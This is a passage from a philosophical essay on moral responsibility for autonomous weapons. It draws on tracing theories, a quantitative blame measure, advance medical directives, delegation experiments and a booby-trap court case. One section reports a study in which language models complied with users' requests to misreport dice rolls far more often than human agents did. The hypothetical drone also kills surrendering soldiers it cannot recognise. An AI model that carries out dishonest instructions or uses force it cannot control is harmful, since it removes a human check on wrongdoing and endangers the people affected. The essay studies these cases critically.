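Two more of Vargas's cases bear on careless commanders. In the first, Ruben comes home from a football game after a few beers and throws his four-year-old niece in the air, as he always does when he greets her. He fails to catch her, and she breaks her leg. He could not have predicted that particular mixture of beer, excitement and wriggling, but Fischer and Tognazzini point out that throwing a child in the air is risky and that habit is no excuse. The same applies to an officer who releases a drone every morning without thinking about it. In the second case, Paulina freezes in terror when an alligator attacks her small son in a Florida park. Fischer and Tognazzini doubt that she is responsible, because she could not move. If she is, they say, it is because she took him there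 without finding out about the wildlife. A commander who never looked at the drone's trial results is in a similar position but has less excuse, because checking them is part of the job.

Shabo (2014), in *More Trouble with Tracing*, thinks this defence works for Jeff only because he decided at a definite time to become a jerk. Many people turn callous gradually, and at no point could they have foreseen the result. Shabo suggests requiring foresight in cases like drunk driving but not for character that forms over years. Releasing a drone is more like drunk driving, since it happens at a known time. Shabo's problem is more likely to arise at a headquarters where, over two hundred patrols, officers gradually approve larger areas and read fewer test reports, though no single approval looks reckless. Timpe (2011), in *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, also defends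 tracing and argues that Vargas's problem is much less serious once we look more closely at what people have to know.

Flummer's *In Defense of Tracing* discusses two philosophers who think we can do without tracing. Matt King explains the drunk-driving cases entirely by recklessness or negligence, and Andrew Khoury denies that people can be responsible for the consequences of their actions at all. Both they and defenders of tracing can blame a commander for a reckless release. But suppose two commanders release identical drones equally recklessly, and only one drone meets a surrendering column and kills people in it. Khoury would find the commanders equally blameworthy, whereas a defender of tracing can also hold the commander who released that drone responsible for the deaths.

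### Tracking and tracing as conditions on control

Dan's accident traces back to his own earlier choice, but a drone's attack may trace back to several people, some of whom have never met. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, adapt guidance control to this situation. They treat the weapon as part of the way people reach and carry out their decisions, and set two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

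The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons or facts did. (For Himmelreich, by contrast, the outcome tracks the order.) Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate failure with software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well only because most of the wolves stood in snow, and it would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf. Similarly, a drone that recognises enemy fighters by their uniforms could pass many tests and still attack soldiers who had put their hands up.

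The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for what it does. Suppose the programmers know exactly what the drone can't recognise but assume that its use is the army's responsibility, while the commanders expect to take the blame but have little idea how the software works. Each group then meets only one part of the condition, so the drone is outside meaningful human control, even though nobody intends to misuse it.

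Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can currently be relied on to meet this condition. They cite Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal, who lists what a general would have to consider before using such a weapon. The list includes whether it can operate lawfully in that place, whether the staff could switch it off immediately and whether the enemy could take it over. Commanders may also feel less responsible for decisions when they depend on computers. A regulation that declares them responsible solves neither problem, so they need training and experience with the weapon.

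Designers have duties too. Airliners carry systems that steer them away from collisions, and in a split-second emergency the pilot normally defers to them. A pilot who neglected to check the system before take-off may be responsible for a crash, even if nobody could have prevented it by the time it happened. But pilots have to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if the pilot checked properly, responsibility may trace back to one of them. So designers ought to build systems that users can check without undue difficulty.

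On this account, a commander can control an attack through an earlier decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject Asaro's view that a human must start each attack, though they think current robots should not start attacks unsupervised in places as unpredictable as a battlefield. They also accept that an attack under meaningful human control can still be wrong. A commander might knowingly use a drone that can't comply with the law of war, because its unlawful attacks bring a military advantage. The commander understands the drone, and it does what the commander wants, so both conditions for meaningful human control hold and the commander is plainly guilty.

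The drone in the surrender case fails the tracking condition because it doesn't respond to raised hands. If responsibility required meaningful human control, the commander would not be responsible, and a worse drone would give him a better excuse. It makes more sense to say that commanders and designers have a duty to ensure that both conditions are met before release. An officer who releases a drone that fails them has already done something wrong at tm, and we can trace the later deaths to that wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven come close to this reading when they say that tracing helps ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent the harm, as well as finding someone to blame afterwards.

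### Makers, planners and politicians

The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) thinks a machine's unpredictability can be a reason to hold the people who use it responsible, whereas Matthias treated it as a reason to excuse them. He argues that if politicians and commanders deploy a weapon that they know, or should know, is unpredictable, they are morally responsible when it does unjust harm. He appeals to the precautionary principle: people who can't tell whether a technology will comply with moral rules have reason to be cautious, and they are responsible for the results if they aren't. His policy note *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)* (2025) states that there is no gap in moral responsibility, even if there is one in law.

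Unpredictability comes in degrees, as Miller recognises. A weapon with a small charge and a short range, which can't learn during a mission and operates over trenches that civilians left long ago, may be predictable enough to use. So a commander who knows that a weapon is somewhat unpredictable is answerable for using it, but blame depends on whether the risk was reasonable.

Miller holds that designers, manufacturers and operators who knew about the risk share the responsibility. In one example, a soldier suspects that a man he sees digging is planting a bomb. A drone crew's analysts confirm this from the video, the commander gives the order, and the operator fires. They all act for a shared end, and each is responsible for their own part and, jointly with the others, for the killing.

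The idea of a shared end fits a drone crew better than a supply chain. The engineer who trained the drone's image recognition three years earlier may never have heard of this commander. Whether people like the engineer are responsible depends on what they knew and could have changed. The manufacturer could have tested the drone in fog, or told the army that it hadn't. Planners chose the area and the hours, and could have kept the drone away from a unit that was close to surrender. Ministers may have put the drone into service before its trials were complete. The commander had that morning's reports and weather forecast. If the manufacturer hid bad test results, it deserves much of the blame, but a commander who had other reasons to doubt the drone is still to blame for ignoring them.

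Miller also argues that institutions can create new responsibilities. Suppose an army gives one officer the job of checking, before each launch, that nobody has changed the drone's software since its trials. If the officer skips the check, he or she is now responsible for a failure that nobody was responsible for before. Assigning such duties can close many gaps in responsibility, but only for the kinds of failure that somebody thought of when designing the job.

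Miller denies that there is a moral gap but still wants to prohibit lethal weapons that no human can override. The commander of such a weapon would be responsible for an attack that Miller thinks nobody should have made possible.

### Putting numbers on blame

*Responsibility and Blame*, a 2004 paper by the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, proposes a measure under which more responsibility for the manufacturer doesn't have to mean less for the commander, although people often talk as if responsibility were a fixed total to be divided. An act's degree of responsibility for an outcome is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that act. An act that isn't a cause of the outcome scores 0. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, every winning vote was decisive, so k is 0 and each of those voters has a responsibility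 of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch before any single vote mattered, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6.

In the surrender case, if nobody would have bombed the column without the commander's launch of the drone, then k is 0 and the launch has a responsibility of 1. The attack may also have depended on the minister's approval and the manufacturer's software, and then each of those scores 1 too. The scores don't have to add up to 1, so holding the manufacturer responsible doesn't lower the commander's score. The mechanic who fuelled the drone also scores 1, because the score measures causal contribution, not guilt. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refinement that accounts for what is normal, which might help to separate the mechanic's routine work from a reckless launch.

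The definition also covers the case Himmelreich set aside. If two commanders each send a drone, and both drones bomb the column at the same moment, each with enough force to kill everyone, each launch has a responsibility of 1/2. This is an odd moral verdict, since an army could halve its officers' responsibility by always sending a spare drone.

Chockler and Halpern define blame as expected responsibility. For each situation a person thought possible before acting, they multiply the act's responsibility in that situation by the probability the person gave it, then add up the results. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle holds live ammunition, but nobody knows which. The marksman who fired that rifle has a responsibility of 1 and the other nine have 0, but if each thought every rifle equally likely to be the live one, all ten have a blame of 1/10.

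The figures for the surrender case are invented for illustration. Suppose the commander believed before launch that there was a 3 per cent chance of a wrongful strike. The launch has a responsibility of 1 if the strike happens and 0 if it doesn't:

blame = (0.03 × 1) + (0.97 × 0) = 0.03

Suppose a reasonable commander would have read the trial reports and put the chance at 10 per cent. By that standard, the blame is 0.10. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar choice of standards for a doctor who doesn't know that a drug is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. Judged by the doctor's own beliefs, the blame for a patient's death is 0, but a lawyer would argue that the doctor should have known about the danger and checked. If only the commander's own beliefs counted, an officer who read no reports and saw no risk would be blameless. One could also use what the commander believes after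 watching the footage, which would bring the blame close to 1. Chockler and Halpern note that different legal theories have treated each of these three sets of beliefs as relevant.

The score describes the decision at tm, when the deaths were unlikely, so it would be the same if the drone had come home without attacking anyone. This is why it can be 0.03 or 0.10, even though that seems absurdly low for the deaths of a column of surrendering soldiers. Similarly, we don't usually blame a surgeon much when a patient dies in a necessary operation that kills 3 per cent of patients.

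The score leaves out much that matters to blame. It is the same whether the strike would kill one person or thirty, whether the commander dreads the strike or secretly hopes for it, and whether or not a safer drone was available. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that their definitions leave out intentions and alternative actions, and that moral judgement seems to need both. They say President Truman was without question partly to blame, in their sense, for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that this doesn't settle whether dropping the bombs was morally reprehensible.

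The low figure accurately describes the risk, but it does not show how much blame the commander deserves. Taking a 10 per cent risk of killing surrendering soldiers could deserve severe blame or none, depending on what the patrol was for and what else the commander could have done. The gap between the two figures may be more useful to investigators than either figure alone, because they can ask why this commander thought the danger was less than a third of what a reasonable person would have thought.

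Small risks also add up. If an army flies 100 patrols, each with an independent 3 per cent chance of a wrongful strike, the chance of at least one such strike is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. A captain who launches one patrol has a degree of blame of 0.03 for a wrongful strike during that patrol. A minister who approves the whole programme, knowing these figures, has a degree of blame of about 0.95 for at least one wrongful strike and, unlike the captain, cannot reasonably expect that nothing will go wrong.

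### Harm that no reasonable person could have foreseen

Suppose everyone takes proper care. The manufacturer tests the drone thoroughly, the planners choose a sensible area, and the commander reads every report. The drone then mistakes raised hands for raised rifles because of an effect of low sun on fresh snow that had not appeared in any trial. Everyone knew that untested conditions sometimes cause errors, but nobody could have foreseen this one, and no army can test every combination of conditions.

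Fischer and Tognazzini would probably say that the commander is not responsible. They discuss the philosopher Angela Smith's example of a woman who forgets a close friend's birthday. If she never wrote the date down, she is at fault. But if she put it on her calendar, set up an email reminder, stuck a note on the bathroom mirror and still forgot, they think her friend would no longer be justified in holding her responsible. Himmelreich would still expect the commander to explain why the patrol was worth the risk, but that is compatible with the commander not being responsible.

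Filler draws on the philosopher Michael Walzer's idea that people who use violence to prevent a greater evil remain responsible for the "moral remainder", the wrong left over even when they chose rightly. Filler wants the humans who decide on the use of force to keep this burden. But Walzer's idea fits best when people know what wrong they are doing. The commander can bear the burden of having knowingly accepted some risk of mistakes, but did not knowingly accept this particular failure.

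This part of Sparrow's gap remains, because soldiers whom no one could lawfully have killed are dead and nobody is to blame. The size of the gap depends partly on the weapon. A drone that keeps learning during its missions can go on failing in new ways, whereas one with fixed software should have fewer undiscovered faults after each investigation. An unforeseen failure can also excuse people only once. After investigators have found the problem with low sun on snow, the next commander to launch that model on a bright winter morning can foresee it. If nobody told that commander, the blame belongs to whoever had the job of passing on the warning.

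## Whether judgement made in advance is as good as judgement made at the time

If a commander's responsibility traces back to tm, a lot depends on how well people can decide in advance. Devitt looks to medicine because doctors have worked for more than 40 years with advance care directives, documents in which people state what treatment they want if they can no longer decide. These directives appeared in the 1970s, when patients wanted a way to refuse treatments such as tube feeding and cardiopulmonary resuscitation near the end of life.

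The comparison is appealing because a person signs a directive after reflecting without time pressure and taking expert advice, and other people later act on it when they can no longer ask the signer, who may die as a result. Devitt allows that the analogy may be flawed, but thinks armed forces can still learn from it, including from cases where directives have failed.

### Margo

Early in his medical training, Andrew Firlik met Margo, a 55-year-old woman with advanced dementia. *Losing persons* quotes his description of her as "undeniably one of the happiest people I have known". The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined that Margo, while still competent, had left a document directing that if she developed Alzheimer's disease, doctors should not treat her for any other serious illness, or should even kill her. In this hypothetical case, she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would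 cure.

Dworkin argues that Margo has a right to "precedent autonomy", meaning that the decisions she made while competent still govern her care. Part of his argument concerns her own good. *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia* explains that Dworkin distinguishes people's experiential interests, in having pleasant experiences, from their critical interests, in leading a life that is meaningful by their own standards. The two can conflict, as when someone keeps up a friendship that causes them much pain. Margo enjoys her days but can no longer think about her life as a whole, so doctors have to rely on her earlier view of it. Dworkin thinks critical interests matter more. According to *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury*, it follows that respecting her earlier wishes also best promotes her overall well-being.

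Dworkin's other argument would apply even if the directive were bad for Margo. We let people smoke although they know it harms them, so we must value their choices for some reason besides the benefits to them. Dworkin's explanation, which *The problem of value change* calls the "integrity view", is that autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives according to their own character and convictions. Margo could do that when she signed the directive but can't now.

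The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replies that doctors should consider the patient's current interests. Dignity and privacy matter a great deal to most competent adults, but Dresser doubts that they affect the well-being of many people with severe dementia. According to *Advance directives as a tool to respect patients' values and preferences*, she concludes that honouring past preferences could seriously harm such patients. If doctors withhold the antibiotics to satisfy a standard Margo no longer holds, she loses a life she enjoys.

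Dworkin and Dresser would still disagree about the antibiotics even if Margo had received the best advice and thought about the document for a year, because their dispute is over whether the person who now bears the consequences has a claim that the earlier decision can't override. Devitt's proposal mostly improves the earlier decision, so it leaves the equivalent question about weapons open.

A more radical objection is that the woman with pneumonia may not be the person who signed the directive. *Navigating Dementia and Delirium*, a 2025 paper, describes this as apparently the most challenging argument against directives in dementia and links it to the philosopher Derek Parfit's work on personal identity. On one common view, people remain the same over time because of psychological connections such as memories, intentions and character traits. If dementia destroys enough of these, the earlier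 Margo was refusing antibiotics for somebody else, which nobody is entitled to do.

Critics of medical directives argue that in the worst case the signer decides the fate of another person. *Eudaimonia and well-being* notes that Dworkin believes Margo remains the same person throughout, and many people who visit a parent with dementia would agree. A commander also remains the same person from one day to the next, but a commander who signs a directive for an armed drone is always deciding the fate of someone else.

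### What happened when hospitals tried it

Doctors have also tested whether planning ahead works in practice. The best-known failure is SUPPORT, a study of seriously ill patients in five American teaching hospitals. In its second phase, which covered 4,804 patients, researchers randomly assigned groups of doctors either to carry on as usual or to receive help. The help included estimates of each patient's chances of survival and a trained nurse who discussed the patient's wishes with everyone involved.

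According to GeriPal's *Legacy of SUPPORT 15 years later*, the help made no difference to any of the five main outcomes in *A controlled trial to improve care for seriously ill hospitalized patients* (Connors and colleagues, 1995). Doctors did not write do-not-resuscitate orders any earlier, and they knew no more about whether their patients wanted CPR. Patients spent as long in intensive care before death and reported as much pain. They used about the same hospital resources, with an adjusted ratio of 1.05 between the two groups (95 per cent confidence interval 0.99 to 1.12), where 1 would mean no difference.

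A smaller trial, published in 2010, had much better results. Karen Detering and colleagues studied 309 inpatients aged 80 or over at a Melbourne hospital and randomly assigned half to planning sessions with trained staff. Within six months, 56 of the patients had died. Doctors had known and followed the wishes of 25 of the 29 who died in the planning group (86 per cent), compared with 8 of the 27 in the other group (30 per cent). Global Family Doctor's *Advanced care planning benefits patients and families* quotes the researchers' conclusion that planning also reduced stress, anxiety and depression among surviving relatives.

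The difference is large, although it is based on few deaths at one hospital. It also follows partly from what the trial measured, because doctors can't follow wishes that nobody has told them, and the planning sessions were designed to get patients to state their wishes. The trial is good evidence that people will act on clear instructions if someone makes the effort to collect them, but weaker evidence that the instructions were the right ones.

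Later trials have mostly been disappointing. Korfage, Carreras and colleagues (2020), in *Advance care planning in patients with advanced cancer*, randomised 23 hospitals in six European countries, with 1,117 patients. Planning did not improve quality of life, though more patients in the planning group had a directive in their hospital file (10 per cent against 3) and more received specialist palliative care (37 per cent against 27). In Germany, Hoffmann, Schnakenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of advance care planning in care dependent community-dwelling older persons (STADPLAN)*, found that planning with nurses did not make older people more active in managing their own health. Stevens, Miranda and colleagues (2024), in *Complex advance care planning intervention in general practice (ACP-GP)*, found no increase in Belgian patients' engagement with planning. By contrast, *Effects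 of Advance Care Planning on End-of-Life Indicators for Nursing Home Residents*, a study from Taiwan, reports fewer hospitalisations among 37 residents who took part in planning than among 33 who had died before the programme began. Because the two groups lived at the home at different times, other changes there could explain the difference.

Even if doctors follow a directive, it could be wrong because the patient has changed their mind. In the systematic review *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (2014), Auriemma and colleagues found that in most studies more than 70 per cent of patients' preferences stayed the same over time. Preferences were more stable among seriously ill patients than among healthier older adults. This is reassuring about most choices, but a doctor who relies on an old document will still sometimes act against what the patient would now want.

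Asking a relative isn't a reliable alternative. In the trial reported in *Do surrogates predict patient preferences more accurately after a physician-led discussion*, caregivers filled in a directive as they thought the patient would, and their answers matched the patients' poorly. After patients and caregivers discussed the document with a doctor, agreement improved or stayed the same on all 12 questions, but the gain was not statistically significant.

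The palliative-care physician Sean Morrison, once a supporter of advance care planning, came to think that it doesn't work. Devitt reports Morrison's view that decisions near the end of life are not simple or logical and shift quickly as a patient's condition changes. In *What's Wrong With Advance Care Planning?* (2021), Morrison and two colleagues argue that planning succeeds only if every step in a series succeeds. Patients have to know what they would want in a situation they have never been in, somebody has to record it accurately, the document has to be at hand in the crisis, and doctors have to read it and act on it. Even if each step in a five-step process independently works nine times in ten, the whole process works only 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

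A weapon would avoid some of these failures, because instructions built into its software can't be misplaced or left unread. Devitt also suggests that planners could restrict a machine to a few functions whose behaviour they find acceptable, which nobody can do with a dying patient. But the first step, imagining an unfamiliar situation well enough to decide about it, is at least as hard for a commander as for a patient, because the commander faces an enemy trying to create surprises. The last step is harder for a drone than for a doctor, who can usually tell whether the patient is in the condition the directive describes.

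### Consent covers only the person who gives it

A patient's directive has authority mainly because it concerns the patient's own body. Patients usually use one to refuse treatment, and doctors already need permission to treat a competent adult. A Jehovah's Witness may carry a card refusing blood transfusions, but the card can't refuse them on a neighbour's behalf. The soldiers in the column, and any civilians near them, have not agreed to anything in the commander's directive.

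Devitt considers a related objection, that commanders may take the process less seriously because they aren't risking their own lives. Devitt replies that they face other risks. They may be legally responsible for the results, and they may suffer moral injury, the lasting distress of having taken part in something they believe was wrong. These risks give commanders a reason to be careful, but they can't replace the consent of the people the weapons endanger, just as a surgeon's fear of being sued can't replace a patient's consent.

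Medicine therefore doesn't supply the precedent Devitt was looking for, in which a decision at tm makes serious harm to other people permissible at tn. The closest medical case is euthanasia. In 2016 a Dutch doctor ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with severe dementia on the basis of a directive she had written. The doctor put a sedative in her coffee without telling her, and relatives held her when she stirred during the procedure. Prosecutors brought charges, a court acquitted the doctor in 2019, and the Dutch Supreme Court confirmed in 2020 that a written request can be enough. But even though the woman had consented in advance to her own death, Dutch law still required the doctor to judge, at the time, that she was suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement.

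Some lessons about procedure carry over from medical directives to drones. Doctors consult a directive only when the patient can't decide, however carefully the patient wrote it. A commander who is asleep at tn can still decide once awake, so a drone's directive should apply only when nobody can reach the commander in time.

Courts and doctors also consider how a directive was made. Devitt notes that a directive based on sustained discussions with experts has more legal weight than one based on a single conversation. Similarly, a commander who worked through the scenarios for weeks would have a better claim to have made a decision than one who signed after a briefing.

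*Efficacy of a Communication-Priming Intervention on Documented Goals-of-Care Discussions in Hospitalized Patients* notes that doctors disagree about the value of advance planning by healthy adults but agree more widely that seriously ill patients should discuss the treatment decisions they face now or soon. For weapons, this favours a directive written for one mission in a known area over a standing document that covers a whole war. However, SUPPORT shows that even discussions with patients already in hospital can change nothing.

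Armies could run a test based on the trial with caregivers. Testers could show a commander a hundred recorded situations, ask what the drone should do in each, and compare the answers with what the drone does under the commander's own directive. If relatives who have known a patient for decades predict the patient's choices poorly, a commander shouldn't assume without checking that software will do better.

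### Deciding before the journey

Medical trials can't compare a patient's earlier judgement with the same patient's judgement at the time, because advance directives matter only once the patient can no longer judge. Behavioural experiments can come closer to that comparison. Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch published a set of experiments in 2019, partly through the US Army Research Laboratory, that tested whether people behave differently when they program a machine beforehand than when they make each decision themselves.

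Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* describes the first experiment. Ninety-six Americans, recruited online, played a simulated driving game with three other people. Whenever their car stopped, they could leave the air conditioning on or turn it off to save energy. Each person did better by leaving it on, but the group did better if everyone turned it off. Half the participants chose at each stop, while the others programmed their car's choice in advance. Over ten rounds, the people who programmed their cars were significantly more likely to turn the air conditioning off.

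The USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019) reports five experiments with 1,225 volunteers in total. Gratch had expected the opposite, because earlier work with human intermediaries suggested that acting through a representative makes people more selfish. The researchers' explanation is that short-term rewards, such as cool air right now, stand out less to someone who is programming a machine. Cosmos' *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition* reports that their second experiment supported this, and that the effect also appeared in an abstract game with no cars.

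In the third experiment, participants could reprogram their cars during the game, and the people who programmed still cooperated more. So the benefit doesn't seem to depend on giving up the power to change one's mind. A commander could plan in advance and keep a way to call the drone back, which would preserve some of the chance to relent that Leveringhaus values.

*Social Decisions and Fairness Change When People's Interests Are Represented* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018) also found, in four earlier studies, that people made fairer decisions when they acted through a machine. The studies used negotiations and the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts the split or leaves both with nothing. *The Influence of Automation and Culture on Human Cooperation* found more cooperation among people who programmed vehicles in advance.

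Grosz and colleagues found that people programmed their agents to bargain harder than they themselves did in person. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found a benefit from delegating in its own experiment, but notes that results in this field seem to depend on the situation.

In most of these studies, participants both decide earlier and act through a machine. Economists have separated the two with the strategy method, in which people state beforehand what they will do in each situation that could arise in a game. Brandts and Charness compared this with ordinary play in *The strategy versus the direct-response method* (2011). Of 29 comparisons, 16 showed no difference, 4 showed a difference and 9 gave mixed results. Where players could punish each other, they tended to punish less when they decided in advance. This suggests that deciding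 early makes little difference to most choices but may restrain anger, which would be an advantage in war.

The driving game also tested cooperation only within the participant's own group, where everyone gained when everyone cooperated. A commander who plans ahead may well become more considerate towards neighbouring units without giving any more thought to enemy civilians. De Melo's examples include whether a drone should gather intelligence for its squad or for the whole platoon, and whether a rescue robot should put local civilians or mission-critical assets first. The game is much closer to the drone example.

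### Vague goals and dishonest dice

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, reached a less encouraging conclusion. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others told a machine how to report for them by writing a rule for each number, choosing one of three sets of example data to train it, or setting a seven-point dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

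The first study had 597 participants, all of whom used the method the researchers assigned. The second had 801, and those in the machine groups could choose whether to delegate. About half did. The results, which count only the people who delegated in the second study's machine groups, were almost the same in both:

| How participants reported the rolls | Honest participants | Honest if they had chosen at random |
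|---|---|---|
| Reported each roll themselves | about 95% | almost none |
| Wrote a rule for each number | about 75% | almost none |
| Chose one of three training sets | about 50% | 33% |
| Set a seven-point dial | about 15% | 14% |

The last column isn't part of the study, but it affects how to read the figures. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so someone who set it without thinking would probably count as a cheat. The 15 per cent figure therefore doesn't prove that 85 per cent of people wanted to cheat, as many may have thought a middle setting sounded reasonable. This is hardly better for a commander, because a careless setting makes the machine behave the same way as a dishonest one.

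Köbis and colleagues argue that vague instructions let people cheat with less guilt. A person who writes "if the die shows 1, report 6" has lied explicitly, but one who turns a dial towards profit can leave the machine to work out the details. A military equivalent might be an instruction to give more weight to speed and less to caution, which the officer can give without ever writing that the drone may attack people whose status is doubtful.

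Writing precise rules did not eliminate cheating. A quarter of the people who wrote explicit rules asked for some cheating, compared with one in twenty of those who reported each roll themselves, a result the researchers had not expected. The rule-writers are the participants most like a commander drafting a directive, so their behaviour counts against the idea that advance decisions are generally more ethical, at least when the person making them stands to gain.

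To test who carries out dishonest instructions, the researchers ran a third study in which 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for 975 paid human agents and four language models. When the instructions asked for full cheating, three of the models complied 98 per cent of the time and the fourth, Llama 3.3, complied 79 per cent of the time. About half the human agents refused, although refusing cost them money. A fourth study replaced the dice with a tax that went to the Red Cross, and again the models complied more often than people did. These models are all old now, so the exact rates matter less than the fact that people given a dishonest order sometimes act as a check on it.

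How much warnings helped depended on their wording. A general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness had little effect on three of the four models in the dice task. The most effective warning flatly prohibited misreporting the dice and came at the end of the user's instructions. Language models that report dice are very different from software that recognises targets, but the result fits the earlier point that a directive needs clauses about what the drone can detect.

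### How it feels to give the order

People who feel that an act is theirs may take more care over it. Psychologists call the feeling of having caused an action and its effects the sense of agency. They often measure it indirectly by asking people to estimate the time between an action and its result, which tends to seem shorter when the action is voluntary.

Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) used this method in *Only giving orders?* to compare people who give orders with people who carry them out. In the first experiment, 36 women in groups of three took turns as commander, agent and "victim". The agent pressed a key that could give the victim a real, painful electric shock, and earned five euro cents for each shock. Sometimes the agent chose freely while the commander watched. At other times the commander chose and gave the order, and both earned the money. A tone followed each key press,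 and the commander and agent each estimated the delay between the two.

Agents who chose freely estimated the delay at 437 milliseconds on average, against 487 when they were following orders. This fairly large effect (Cohen's d of 0.73, or about three-quarters of a standard deviation) suggests that obeying orders weakened their sense of agency. But the commanders showed no corresponding increase in theirs, with estimates averaging 477 milliseconds when they gave the orders and 475 when they only watched.

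The results were different when the researchers asked participants directly. Participants rated their responsibility at 89 per cent as free agents, 81.5 per cent as commanders and 41 per cent as agents under orders. Caspar and colleagues suspect that commanders know they ought to feel responsible and answer accordingly. That is possible, but they may also have correctly judged that the decision was theirs, which people can do without any special feeling.

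In a second experiment, with 33 women, commanders gave orders by pressing a key. They rated their responsibility at 90 per cent when the agent had to obey, 64 per cent when a computer passed on either their order or its opposite at random, and 42 per cent when the agent was free to disobey. If the same pattern holds for machines, commanders would feel more responsible for a reliable drone than for an erratic one, whose unpredictability would give them a psychological excuse as well as a philosophical one.

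The evidence is inconsistent on whether people are crueller when someone else presses the key. In the first experiment, participants chose slightly more shocks as commanders than as free agents (31.6 out of 60, against 29.2), but in the second they chose fewer (31.3 against 36.3). The researchers suggest that agents chose more shocks in the second experiment because the victim couldn't tell whether the agent or the commander had decided, but they came up with this explanation after seeing the results.

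In a later study, *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022) had commanders send their orders either to a person or to a mechanical device that pressed the button to shock the victim. The commanders' sense of agency was about the same in both cases. One brain response to the victim's shock was stronger when the device delivered it, so this doesn't support the fear that robots numb commanders more than human subordinates do. However, brain scans showed less activity in regions linked to empathy when people gave or passed on orders than when people in an earlier experiment delivered the shocks themselves.

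The researchers note that when a result comes more than about four seconds after an action, people's estimates of time no longer reflect changes in their sense of agency. The method therefore can't measure a commander's sense of agency over a strike that happens hours after the drone leaves.

### From air conditioning to weapons

The driving game and the dice game seem to give opposite answers about machines and ethics, but they tempt people in different ways. In the driving game, people were tempted by immediate comfort, which planning ahead made less prominent. In the dice game, they were tempted by money, which was just as attractive in advance, and delegating let them take it without saying so. Both temptations exist in war. Deciding early might protect a commander against anger or panic, but it won't remove a steady wish to win quickly or avoid losses among the commander's own troops.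 If the directive is vague, that wish can influence what the drone does without anyone writing it down.

So the experiments modestly support Devitt's view that deliberation in advance can make decisions fairer, as long as the instructions are specific and the planners have no strong reason to cheat. None of the experiments involved lethal force. Nobody could gain more than 25 cents by lying about the dice, and the people who received shocks had agreed to them. The participants were not officers who had spent weeks in simulation with lawyers and engineers, and such preparation might well improve decisions.

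The experiments also measured whether people chose generously or honestly, which is only part of judging well. A commander can be scrupulously fair at tm and still send a drone to bomb the column, because the commander does not know that its soldiers will surrender. To compare judgement made in advance with judgement made at the time, researchers could give officers the same simulated patrols, with half deciding as events unfold and half relying on directives they wrote a week earlier. A panel that knew all the facts could then count how many people each group had wrongly killed.

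## What traps, mines and automatic retaliation show about harm arranged in advance

A patient's directive concerns the patient's own body, but people also set devices that will injure someone else while they are away. Judges, diplomats and philosophers have had to decide when this is permissible.

### The shotgun in the bedroom

In 1957 Bertha Briney inherited an Iowa farmhouse where nobody lived. Over the next ten years intruders broke its windows and took household goods. She and her husband Edward boarded up the house and posted "no trespass" signs. In June 1967 they tied a 20-gauge shotgun to an iron bed and ran a wire from the bedroom doorknob to the trigger. Edward first aimed it to hit an intruder in the stomach, then lowered it to the legs at Bertha's suggestion. Nobody could see the gun from outside, and no sign mentioned it.

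Five weeks later Marvin Katko, who worked at a petrol station, broke in with a friend to look for old bottles and fruit jars. He opened the bedroom door, and the shot blew away much of his lower right leg. He spent 40 days in hospital. Katko pleaded guilty to larceny and paid a $50 fine, then sued the Brineys. A jury awarded him $20,000 in compensation and $10,000 in punitive damages, and the Supreme Court of Iowa's *Katko v. Briney* (1971) upheld the verdict. (The judges did not decide whether punitive damages are proper in such a case, because the Brineys had not raised the point at the trial.)

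The court relied on section 85 of the Restatement of Torts, a summary of American law on civil wrongs that judges often follow. Under that section, a landowner "cannot do indirectly and by a mechanical device" what they could not do in person. Edward Briney could not lawfully have sat in the bedroom and shot an unarmed man for taking jars, so he could not set a gun to do it. A warning sign would not have changed this, because under the same passage owners cannot gain the right by giving notice.

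The rule can also work in the owner's favour. Bohlen and Burns (1926), in *The Privilege to Protect Property by Dangerous Barriers and Mechanical Devices*, found that American courts largely agreed that owners are not liable if the device injures someone they could lawfully have shot themselves. If the Brineys had been asleep in the house and the man at the bedroom door had come to murder them, the shot would have been justified, even though the gun, the wire and the decision to set them were the same.

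Under this rule, an earlier decision has no authority of its own. Whether it permits the harm depends on the facts at tn, in particular on what a person at the scene would have been entitled to do. The same order to a patrol drone could be valid when the drone destroys an enemy truck at noon but not when it bombs a surrendering column at one o'clock.

### Mistakes by people and mistakes by devices

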